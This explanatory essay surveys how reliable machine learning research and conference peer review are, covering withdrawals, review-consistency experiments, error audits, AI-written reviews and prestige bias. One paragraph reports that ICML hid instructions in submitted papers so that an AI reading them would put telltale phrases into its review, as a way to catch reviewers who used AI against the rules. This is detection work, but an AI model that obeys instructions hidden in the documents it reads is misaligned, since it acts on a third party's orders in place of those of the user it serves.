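A paper can go from preprint to publication unchanged and still be wrong. Suppose a team reports a score of 90% on a benchmark, and nobody notices that some of the test questions were in the model's training data. Reviewers, who seldom rerun experiments, ask for one more table and recommend acceptance. The published version is nearly identical to the preprint and contains the same false result. A high similarity score between the two versions could therefore mean that the preprint was sound or that the reviewers missed a problem. How often machine learning reviewers miss problems has to be measured separately.

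Many sound papers never reach a journal or conference. Sommer and colleagues found that preprints in prevention research went unpublished mainly because journals rejected them or the researchers lacked time, and a lack of time has nothing to do with the results. In computer science, Lin and colleagues point out that arXiv's founders and administrators have posted papers about arXiv itself with no intention of publishing them elsewhere. Their sample also includes the better-known ADADELTA, a 2012 paper on a method for adjusting how quickly a neural network learns. It never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue but had more than 3,000 citations by 2019.

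ADADELTA is an exception among unpublished preprints. In Lin's sample, the median unpublished preprint had one citation and the median published one had ten, and 37.2% of the unpublished ones had none. The unpublished group therefore probably contains more weak work. But publication itself brings readers, and citations measure attention at least as much as correctness, so we can't tell from the gap how many of the uncited papers are wrong.

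### Withdrawals

A withdrawal can be more informative, because authors sometimes state what went wrong. To withdraw a paper from arXiv, they add a new version marked as withdrawn, usually with a comment, and the earlier versions stay available.

Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) worked with arXiv to collect these comments in a dataset called WithdrarXiv. It covers arXiv's whole history up to September 2024 and includes more than 14,000 withdrawn papers out of roughly 2.5 million. A language model sorted the comments into ten reasons, and its choices closely matched human labels for 1,620 of them. The most common reason was a factual, methodological or other critical error, with 6,018 cases (about 40%). Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, 2,843 had become part of another paper, and only 136 were withdrawn for plagiarism.

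Withdrawal rates for some sections of arXiv, from Rao and colleagues:

| Section | Share of papers withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Machine Learning | 1.3% |
| Computer Vision | 1.5% |
| Combinatorics (mathematics) | 4.7% |
| Differential Geometry (mathematics) | 8.0% |

Rao and colleagues take the high withdrawal rates in mathematics as a sign of systematic difficulty in validating mathematical research. It seems at least as likely that mathematicians withdraw papers more readily because an error is more likely to invalidate the whole paper. A proof with an unfixable gap proves nothing, whereas a machine learning paper with an inflated result still has a method and some code, and its authors can post a correction or do nothing. Habits and rules also seem to matter. Nicholson and colleagues found only 72 withdrawn papers among 98,023 on bioRxiv, less than 0.1%, and biologists probably don't make a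 hundredth as many mistakes as geometers.

Rao and colleagues found roughly the same mix of reasons for withdrawal within the larger subjects as across arXiv. If about 40% of withdrawals in Machine Learning are also for errors, then authors have withdrawn around one in 200 papers there after admitting a serious mistake. The true share of papers with serious mistakes is at least that high and could be many times higher.

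Withdrawal comments are often too vague to learn from. *WithdrarXiv-Check*, a smaller dataset described in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), was meant for testing whether language models can find errors in papers. Only 1,225 cases qualified, because the comment had to name the error and a reader had to be able to find it in the manuscript. The dataset left out vague comments, such as one blaming "some mistakes", and errors that a reader couldn't have seen, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. Experimental machine learning is especially prone to errors that readers can't see.

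Publishers can retract computing papers after publication, but they rarely do. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions. Retraction rates ranged from 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier, a large commercial publisher, to 320 at Hindawi. The rate at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the main publishers of computer science, was 5.65. The 1.3% withdrawal rate in arXiv's Machine Learning section equals 130 per 10,000.

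That gap could be read as evidence that peer review works. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions at the University of Zagreb, said that withdrawn preprints and retracted articles have such different profiles because peer review generally catches factual and methodological errors before publication.

That may be true of some journals, but the ACM's record suggests another reason for the gap. A single incident accounts for 98.3% of its 354 retractions, leaving six others in a catalogue going back to 1997. The first retraction came in 2020, and none was for misconduct, plagiarism or concerns about data. The ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". The lack of a retraction notice on a published computing paper is therefore very weak evidence that its results have held up.

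## How reliable is peer review at machine learning conferences?

Publishers rarely retract computing papers, so a "peer-reviewed" label is little more reliable than the review behind it. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR's chairs write that review helps people who must make policy, business or personal decisions based on research they can't assess themselves. The chairs add that reviewers judge both correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance, which is "entirely subjective". Acceptance therefore means that a few people were satisfied with some combination of a paper's correctness and significance.

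### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) went back over the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 chairs repeated the exercise with more papers and without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

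| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

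The 2014 and 2021 experiments had almost the same results, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. Many researchers thought this growth had made review noisier, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence of that. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) cites the 2021 experiment as showing that arbitrariness grows with scale, but the experiment did not find this. The 2014 sample was small, though. Cortes and Lawrence think a rerun could have kept anywhere from 38% to 64% of the accepted papers, so a moderate change between the two years could have gone unnoticed.

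NeurIPS received more than three times as many papers in 2026 as in 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at the new size. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) still had to calibrate their simulation of conference review in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* to the 2014 and 2021 results.

### How 23% turns into half

Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. The committees disagreed on 25.9%, so the result should not have been a surprise. But the finding that half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee did cause a stir, and it is what the field remembers.

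Both figures describe the same decisions. Scaled to 1,000 papers, the 2021 results look like this:

- both committees accept 112 papers;
- each committee accepts another 115 that the other rejects;
- both committees reject 658.

The two committees disagreed on 230 of the 1,000 papers, or 23%. Each committee accepted 227 papers, and the other rejected 115 of those, or about half. The disagreement rate is lower across all papers because both committees rejected about two-thirds of them.

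The share of accepted papers that would change is the disagreement rate divided by twice the acceptance rate. Here that is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 0.51. The 2 is there because each committee accepted half of the papers they disagreed on. At the same 23% disagreement rate, under a quarter of accepted papers would change at a conference that accepted half of its submissions.

Two committees choosing at random at this acceptance rate would differ on 35.1% of papers, and 77% of the accepted papers would change. On both measures, NeurIPS did about a third better than random selection. Beygelzimer and colleagues also considered a stricter conference, in which each committee accepted only the papers it had picked for talks and "spotlights" (the ones a conference singles out for attention). The committees would have accepted 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three, which is only slightly better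 than chance.

The organisers then asked the senior reviewers on split papers what had happened, and got answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. For policymakers, the most important cases are those in which one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other missed. The chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, including one it wanted as a spotlight, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. With a single committee, as at an ordinary conference, papers like these could easily have been accepted.

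### Did the scores predict citations?

Consistent decisions could still be bad ones. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. To see whether the 2014 reviewers had picked the right papers, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations each paper had seven years later.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' ratings of each paper's likely impact had a slightly higher correlation with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' stated confidence in their reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence partly reflects how clearly the paper was written, and clear papers probably attract more citations.

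Among rejected papers, review scores correlated weakly with citations (0.22). Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the review process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewing at the 2014 NeurIPS conference was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is a fair summary of their data, but the data are weaker evidence than they seem. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and later citations was only about 0.05. However, nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when one measure covers a narrow range, so scores may track quality across all submissions better than that figure suggests. For rejected papers, Cortes and Lawrence could find only 680 of 1,264, and the missing ones are probably weaker on average. Citations are also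 only a rough guide to whether a paper is right.

Rejected papers could still be valuable. Other venues published 427 of the 1,264, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Mistakes in accepted papers

None of this shows how often accepted papers are wrong. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues tried to count mistakes directly in *To Err Is Human* (2025). They had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, read 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It looked only for errors with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a broken proof or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass by the same model removed false alarms and marked mistakes that might change a result or its interpretation.

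The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most of them minor, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 36.0% of the papers from TMLR, 30.8% of those from NeurIPS and 23.8% of those from ICLR. At NeurIPS the average rose from 3.8 mistakes in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker was given only the first ten pages.

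Bianchi's team then went through 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60%. Taken at face value, those two rates imply about six and a half real mistakes per paper, though planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The label "substantive" is less reliable. The checker applied it to 76 of the confirmed mistakes and the human readers to 86, but they agreed on only 62.

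Some of the confirmed mistakes are serious. In one ICLR 2020 paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. In an ICLR 2021 paper, the person checking a theorem showed it was false with a counterexample that used two-node graphs.

Bianchi's team ran the checker only on published papers, so the audit doesn't show how many errors reviewers caught. There is no matching count for rejected submissions or for the same papers before review. The checker also examined only the papers, so it couldn't have caught bugs in the code behind them.

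### References that don't exist

An invented reference is a less serious error than a false theorem, but it is easier to detect. Anyone can look up a reference, so when an invented one is published, neither the authors nor the reviewers checked it. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1%, contained fabricated citations. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined every paper published at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, including workshops, and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those were from EMNLP 2025, and over 100 of the EMNLP papers had passed review for the main conference or for Findings, its companion volume.

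The papers' results may still be correct, but these counts show that reviewers rarely check references, which makes it harder to believe that they routinely check things that take longer.

ICLR has since started checking papers for invented references. For its 2026 conference, software compared each paper's references with several databases and a web search (ICLR, 2026). The software raised many false alarms, for instance over foreign titles that authors had translated into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. This took a lot of work, even though invented references are the easiest kind of error to catch. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

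### Can anyone reproduce the results?

*RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published machine learning papers. When the original team had released code, data and the trained model, the strongest agent overall reproduced 41% of papers. Its success rate fell to 27% when it had to train the model itself and to 12% when there was no code, where a different agent did best at 15%.

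An agent can fail because it ran out of time or misread the instructions, and stronger agents often recovered only part of a result, so the 41% figure does not mean that 59% of papers are wrong. The drop from 41% to 12% is probably more useful, because it shows how hard it is to confirm even a correct paper without code. Conferences can accept such a paper anyway.

### More papers than reviewers

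The number of submissions has grown very fast. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from ICLR's retrospective and Arbuzov and colleagues.

| Conference | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| NeurIPS | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 |

Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, a third-party count, gives slightly higher totals for ICLR 2026 (19,809 submissions, and review scores for 19,814), probably because it includes some papers that ICLR ruled invalid. ICML, the other big general machine learning conference, had 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026). In language processing, *what is the purpose of acl conferences* (Reiter, 2026) reports 17,000 papers in one 2026 reviewing cycle, up from 8,000 in the same cycle a year earlier. Arbuzov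 and colleagues, citing Nature, expect ICLR 2027 to pass 60,000 submissions.

For a while, conferences kept up with submissions by recruiting more reviewers. ICLR's reviewer list more than doubled, from 8,950 in 2024 to 18,325 in 2025. In 2026, 18,054 people wrote its 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. The 2025 figure counts everyone on the list and the 2026 figure only those who wrote a review, so the comparison is inexact, but ICLR apparently added few reviewers in 2026 while receiving 68% more papers. The load on area chairs, who are supposed to catch bad reviews, had already grown from 11.6 submissions per chair in 2024 to 14.1 in 2025.

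Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the 2026 NeurIPS reviews took 184,000 hours, assuming two hours for a review "done properly". Nobody knows how many of the reviews met that standard.

Conferences have responded mainly by limiting submissions. For 2027, ICLR caps authors at 20 papers each. Authors who have never published at a major conference may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. ICLR's chairs say that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The conference rejected a quarter of those before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The chairs admit that the one-paper rule gives qualified reviewers an incentive to offer themselves as co-authors on papers they didn't work on.

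The limits may not reduce the reviewing load much. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's 2026 authors submitted more than 20 papers. In Arbuzov's simulation, the rule for new authors blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of reviewing hours, and the blocked papers are about as good as the ones let in. Arbuzov and colleagues argue for a redesign of their own, and their model uses a past acceptance as a proxy for being a qualified reviewer. If the real qualification separates strong authors from weak ones better than that proxy does, the simulation underestimates the rule's benefit.

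### Reviews that a machine wrote

Some reviewers have had language models write their reviews. Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, classified 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

That 21% depends heavily on how the detector separates AI-written reviews from AI-polished ones. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares its own detector with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's tool classified 24% of these reviews as fully AI-generated, and Sem-Detect classified 5%. Most of the gap comes from reviews that Sem-Detect treated as human judgments polished by a model, a category that included 61% of reviews by its count and 32% by Pangram's. Nobody knows the true figures for these reviews, but both tools classified most of them as at least partly AI-assisted. The distinction between polishing and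 writing matters because a reviewer who fixes their English with a chatbot has still read the paper.

ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use but did not punish them for it if their judgments were sound. It ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could treat a flag from both as one sign of a poor review. ICLR removes reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews.

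ICML went further with reviewers who were banned from using AI. According to Semafor's *ai conference rejects papers over ai use*, the organisers hid instructions in the papers telling any AI that read them to include telltale phrases in the review. This caught about 2% of authors, and ICML rejected hundreds of their papers because they had used AI to review other people's work, not to write their own, as the headline suggests. ICML also had a more flexible policy that allowed many kinds of AI help if authors consented.

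It is unclear whether AI assistance makes reviews worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) points out that many studies infer AI use from finished reviews, so they can't isolate what the AI changed. In earlier work that the paper cites, detectors often labelled human-written reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished them. At a large conference, even a low error rate would mean hundreds of wrongful accusations. Review scores don't settle whether AI makes reviews worse either, since they can't show whether a reviewer noticed a broken proof.

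Authors also use AI to write submissions. In the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, 28.2% of submissions (273 of 969) got the maximum AI score from Pangram, an AI-text detector. NeurIPS cautions that this score indicates substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not that AI wrote every word.

During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that runs the review process, and released the names of authors and reviewers for many of the papers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before authors had replied, and gave each paper a new area chair. The conference says that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, but the new area chairs had to guess how discussions would have ended.

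### What review is still good for

Defenders of peer review often argue that it removes weak papers more consistently than it ranks good ones. The 2021 experiment supports this less than it first appears to. On a second review, 85% of rejected papers would have been rejected again and only 49% of accepted papers would have been accepted again, but most of that gap comes from the conference's high rejection rate. A lottery that rejected 77% of submissions, as the conference did, would also reject 77% of the rejected papers a second time.

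Arbuzov's simulation is better support. In it, a paper in the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance, a paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% has about even odds, and one in the top 0.5% has a 98% chance. So review is fairly dependable at the extremes and close to random around the cut-off. It is also poor at telling good accepted papers from excellent ones, since even a top-0.5% paper becomes a spotlight or a talk only 37% of the time. The model defines a paper's quality as what reviewers as a group would think of it if there were enough of them, so a mistake that nearly every reviewer would overlook doesn't lower it.

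Even so, about one accepted paper in ten comes from the bottom half, because the bottom half contains so many papers. Someone who reads only accepted papers will therefore see far fewer weak ones than someone who reads everything on arXiv, though it is hard to say how many fewer because not everything on arXiv is submitted to a conference.

Review can also improve a paper whether it is accepted or rejected. ICLR lets authors update their manuscripts while reviewers are discussing them, and rejected authors can use the reviews to revise before submitting elsewhere. Few studies measure this effect directly in machine learning. The closest evidence comes from an AI tool that Google offers authors for feedback before they submit. ICLR (2026) reports that in ICML's trial of the tool, 31% of responding authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of it. Of those with theoretical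 results, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Satisfied authors were probably more likely to respond, and the feedback came from AI rather than human reviewers. But the figures suggest that many papers have problems their authors are willing to fix once someone points them out.

ICLR's chairs also argue that authors who expect review do more careful work before they submit. If they are right, some of the benefit of review is already in the preprint, and comparisons with the published version would miss it.

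## Does a famous name or institution help a paper get accepted?

Conferences accept a larger share of papers from well-known authors than from unknown ones, but that alone doesn't show favouritism, because well-known authors may write better papers. The best way to separate the two explanations is to give the same paper to several reviewers and show the authors' names to only some of them.

### Trials with and without names

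WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, ran such a trial for its 2017 meeting. It had always used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote a paper but authors don't know who reviewed it. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report splitting 242 reviewers at random into two equal groups and showing authors' names and affiliations to only one group. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 papers received only three reviews.

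Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from reviewers who couldn't see the names as a measure of each paper's quality. They then checked whether the other reviewers recommended acceptance more often than that measure predicted. For three kinds of paper, they did:

| The paper has an author who is | Papers | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous (at least 3 earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications) | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
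| At one of the top 50 computer science universities | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |

These figures are odds, not probabilities. If a reviewer who couldn't see the names had a 20% chance of recommending a paper, one who could see them would have about a 29% chance if the paper had a famous author, 28% if it came from a top university and 34% if it came from a top company. Reviewers who saw names gave almost the same average score as those who didn't, so higher scores for some papers were offset by lower scores for others.

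The trial's weak point is its measure of quality. Two reviewers who read the same paper without names agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores miss some real differences between papers. If papers from Google are better in ways that two scores don't capture, the model counts the extra quality as an effect of the name. *The role of author identities in peer review* also refers to published concerns about the trial's design and methods.

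WSDM asks reviewers to bid for papers, which gives them some say in what they review. Those who saw names bid for about a fifth fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9, and leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. Some may have bid for a paper because they already admired the author's work. The trial ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it shows that seeing names affected recommendations, but not whether it affected acceptances.

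The trial appeared both as a preprint and in a journal. The journal version, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, reports the same three odds and corrects the preprint's statement that reviewers who saw names bid for more papers. But it also reports 974 and 983 reviewers in the two groups, which are almost certainly the numbers of reviews. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* repeats that mistake.

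A trial in finance used a single paper, which avoided the problem of measuring quality. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. For *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), the editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 people to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers couldn't look up the authors.

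The cleanest comparison comes from the 313 reviewers who agreed to review before seeing any name:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions, although every copy had the same data and conclusions.

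The penalty for being unknown is less certain than the bonus for being famous. In two other groups, the invitation email already named Smith or Inoua. Reviewers who knew Inoua had written the paper when they agreed to review it were milder than those who found out later. They still rated it worse than reviewers of the anonymous version did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. Huber's team also chose an extreme pair of authors and tested one paper at one journal, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to an ordinary professor and an ordinary student.

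Other studies found weaker evidence of the same effect. In the field experiment reported in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, 530 conference submissions were reviewed both with and without names. Papers with more senior co-authors did better when the names were shown. The two processes agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, but the study attributes part of that disagreement to ordinary noise in reviewing. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias* covers a broader range of fields, including the social and health sciences, and found weak evidence of such bias in the review of abstracts. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains why such experiments are scarce and their results sometimes conflict. Journals and conferences usually forbid authors to submit a paper to two places at once, and few organisers want to experiment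 with decisions that affect careers.

### What changed when ICLR hid the names

ICLR, which publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, moved from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, compared the years before and after the change. They found no steady shift in scores across all levels of prestige. They then divided each year's papers into thirds by their authors' citation counts. Scores for the most-cited third fell in 2018, while scores for the other two-thirds stayed about the same. There was no similar change between 2018 and 2019, when review was double-blind in both years.

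The drop in scores had no detectable effect on which papers ICLR accepted. Sun and colleagues say this is because ICLR was then accepting about half of submissions, and most papers by the best-known authors were good enough to get in anyway. The same drop might matter more now that ICLR is more selective.

Reviewers also disagreed more after the change. A summary of the work, Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), describes this as a loss of reliability. But some of the earlier agreement may have come from reviewers reacting to the same famous names, and losing that agreement doesn't make review worse.

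Sun and colleagues also found that papers ICLR rejected in 2018 had fewer citations after two years than those it rejected in 2017, and concluded that double-blind review was better at identifying weak papers. This conclusion is less convincing because the share of papers that authors posted online only after the decision also rose, from 12.3% to 54.9%, and early posting can affect citations in ways unrelated to quality.

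*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) examined ICLR 2020, after two years of double-blind review. The paper tested whether, among submissions with the same average review score, area chairs were more likely to accept those with a prominent last author, who in machine learning is usually the senior researcher. The study measured prominence by citations per paper. The average last author had an advantage equivalent to 0.16 points on the review score, and a last author two standard deviations above average had an advantage of 0.29 points. (This is a different Tran from the one who studied comments to US agencies.)

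Both advantages are relative to an author with no citations, so the gap between a star and an average senior author is only 0.13 points. In Tran's model, that gap raises a 50% chance of acceptance to about 58%.

The effect of institutions was less consistent. Papers from the ten highest-ranked universities had a 0.15-point advantage. After Tran's team accounted for the last author's citations, the advantage shrank to about 0.12 and its p-value rose to 0.072. The team still calls this significant, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of the advantage came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, though a few universities are likely to stand out by chance when ten are tested separately. Google and DeepMind papers had no advantage, although 26 of the 115 area chairs worked there, and Microsoft papers did worse than expected. At WSDM, by contrast, top companies had the largest advantage.

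### How arXiv undoes the blinding

If names affected decisions at a double-blind conference, some of the people deciding must have known or guessed them. arXiv makes that easy, because ICLR and NeurIPS let authors post preprints under their names before or during review. Tomkins and Heavlin's *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (2017) acknowledged that preprints can make double-blind review difficult.

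In Tran's data, papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell that were on arXiv during review had a 0.67-point advantage. For other universities, the effect of being on arXiv was small and not statistically significant. But Tran's team chose those three universities because they already stood out, so the 0.67 figure is probably too high.

Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) sorted about 5,000 submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020 into four groups by how well known the authors were. In the best-known group, ICLR accepted a larger share of papers already on arXiv than of the rest, while in the least-known group it accepted a smaller share. The link between names and scores was clearest when reviewers had little confidence in their reviews, which fits the idea that unsure reviewers rely on the name.

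Bharadhwaj and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation. They also seem to have chosen the direction of their test after looking at their charts, which makes a statistically significant result easier to get.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how posting a paper early affects its chances of acceptance. They matched 1,486 papers that were on arXiv before the review deadline with similar papers that were not, using 18 characteristics such as topic, length and the authors' citations. The acceptance rate was about 10 percentage points higher for the early papers. But those papers also received about twice as many citations over three years, which suggests that they were better to begin with.

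The team used citations to control for that difference in quality. Suppose ICLR accepts early papers 10 percentage points more often than their matches, and early papers are also 8 points more likely to become highly cited. If quality contributes equally to both gaps, and posting early doesn't itself increase citations, posting early accounts for the remaining 2 points. Elazar and colleagues did this calculation in nine ways. The effect was below 4 points in seven and statistically indistinguishable from zero in four. If posting early does increase citations, as many researchers believe, the method subtracts too much and the true effect is larger.

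A small average effect is compatible with what Bharadhwaj's team found. If posting helped famous authors and hurt unknown ones by the same amount, the average would be zero. Elazar and colleagues therefore also compared groups of authors, and found no significant differences. Before the correction for citations, papers from the ten top-ranked institutions gained 2.4 points from early posting, while lower-ranked groups gained about 12. If posting worked by revealing prestigious names, the top institutions should have gained more. But the estimates for each group are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for famous authors.

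The ACL used to restrict when authors could post preprints, partly to protect lesser-known researchers. It dropped that rule on 12 January 2024, the same day Elazar's team learned that a conference had accepted their paper. Their preprint had been public for more than six months by then, and they say they are unlikely to find out whether it influenced the decision.

### The evidence from ICLR 2026

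In November 2025, an OpenReview leak disrupted ICLR 2026 and also exposed names at ACL, KDD, ICML and other conferences. Some researchers then called for open review, in which reviewers would always see the authors' names. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how that would affect authors, using 18,789 rated submissions to ICLR 2026.

They treated a paper as "open" if it was on arXiv before review began, and as "blind" if it still wasn't there when ICLR announced its decisions. They left out papers posted in between. Among the 13,726 papers that received a final decision, 37.8% were open and 48.8% were blind.

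Their model gives each author a reputation, r, and assumes that papers from authors with that reputation have an average quality, q(r). It then predicts a paper's rating:

- when names are hidden, rating = q(r) + g × (average reputation of all authors);
- when names are visible, rating = q(r) + g × r.

The number g measures how much reviewers reward reputation for its own sake. When names are hidden, reviewers can't tell authors apart, so every paper gets the same bonus. When names are visible, authors with above-average reputations gain and the others lose. Ratings can rise with reputation in both cases, because paper quality, q(r), may rise too. Well-known authors may have more computing power, more experienced co-authors and colleagues who can point out problems before submission. If q(r) is the same for open and blind papers, g is the slope of ratings against reputation for open papers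 minus the slope for blind papers.

Zhao and colleagues placed institutions in ten tiers, using a university ranking and, for companies, a language model's judgement. This table shows how many points a paper's average rating rose for each step up the tiers, on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10:

| Reputation based on | Blind papers | Open papers | Difference (g) | Difference from bottom tier to top | p-value |
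|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

In the last row, papers from the top tier scored higher than those from the bottom tier by 0.64 points among open papers and 0.45 points among blind papers. So about 70% of the advantage existed without a preprint to reveal the names. The remaining 0.19 points is small, since ICLR ratings go up in steps of two, and when a paper has four reviews, one reviewer moving up one step raises the average by 0.5.

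Two of the three differences are statistically significant, but only the one based on all authors would remain so after a correction for three tests. Zhao and colleagues also tried four measures based on publication records, such as citation counts. These mostly showed differences in the same direction, but the team didn't test them for significance because too few authors had usable records.

They call their estimate an upper bound because authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions and may post their best work. That is only partly right, because many reviewers of "open" papers probably never saw the preprint, and some reviewers of "blind" papers probably guessed the authors. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

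The effect was strongest near the acceptance line. For open papers, each step up the tiers raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for a rating of at least 2 and 0.3 points for at least 7. This is partly because most papers have middling ratings, so a small increase moves many of them past a line in the middle and few past a line at either end. But the middle is also where ICLR decides which papers to accept.

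Zhao's paper is a preprint, and its reference list gives mostly the wrong authors for Elazar's study. That doesn't affect the numbers, but it is another reason to check for the same pattern elsewhere.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, found a similar gap in different years. They examined 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose review scores put them close to the acceptance line, where the area chair's judgement matters most. At equal scores, ICLR's acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors before the decision, and only 0.2 points when none had.

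The evidence for the overall gap is weak, because gaps this large often appeared when Ibrahim's team shuffled the prestige labels at random. They then repeated the analysis, as planned in advance, on 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026. The gap was 2.8 points, larger than random shuffling would usually produce. But new area chairs made the 2026 decisions after the OpenReview leak, so some of them may have known the authors' names without any preprint.

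An acceptance gap at equal scores could still be fair if area chairs notice quality that the scores miss. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by looking at what happened to the papers later. If area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, the papers they accepted from those authors should turn out better than others with the same scores. Instead, those papers received fewer citations. The team found no sign of a higher standard in any of its measures, which included what later happened to rejected papers. But prestige can attract citations, so the test could miss a real bias.

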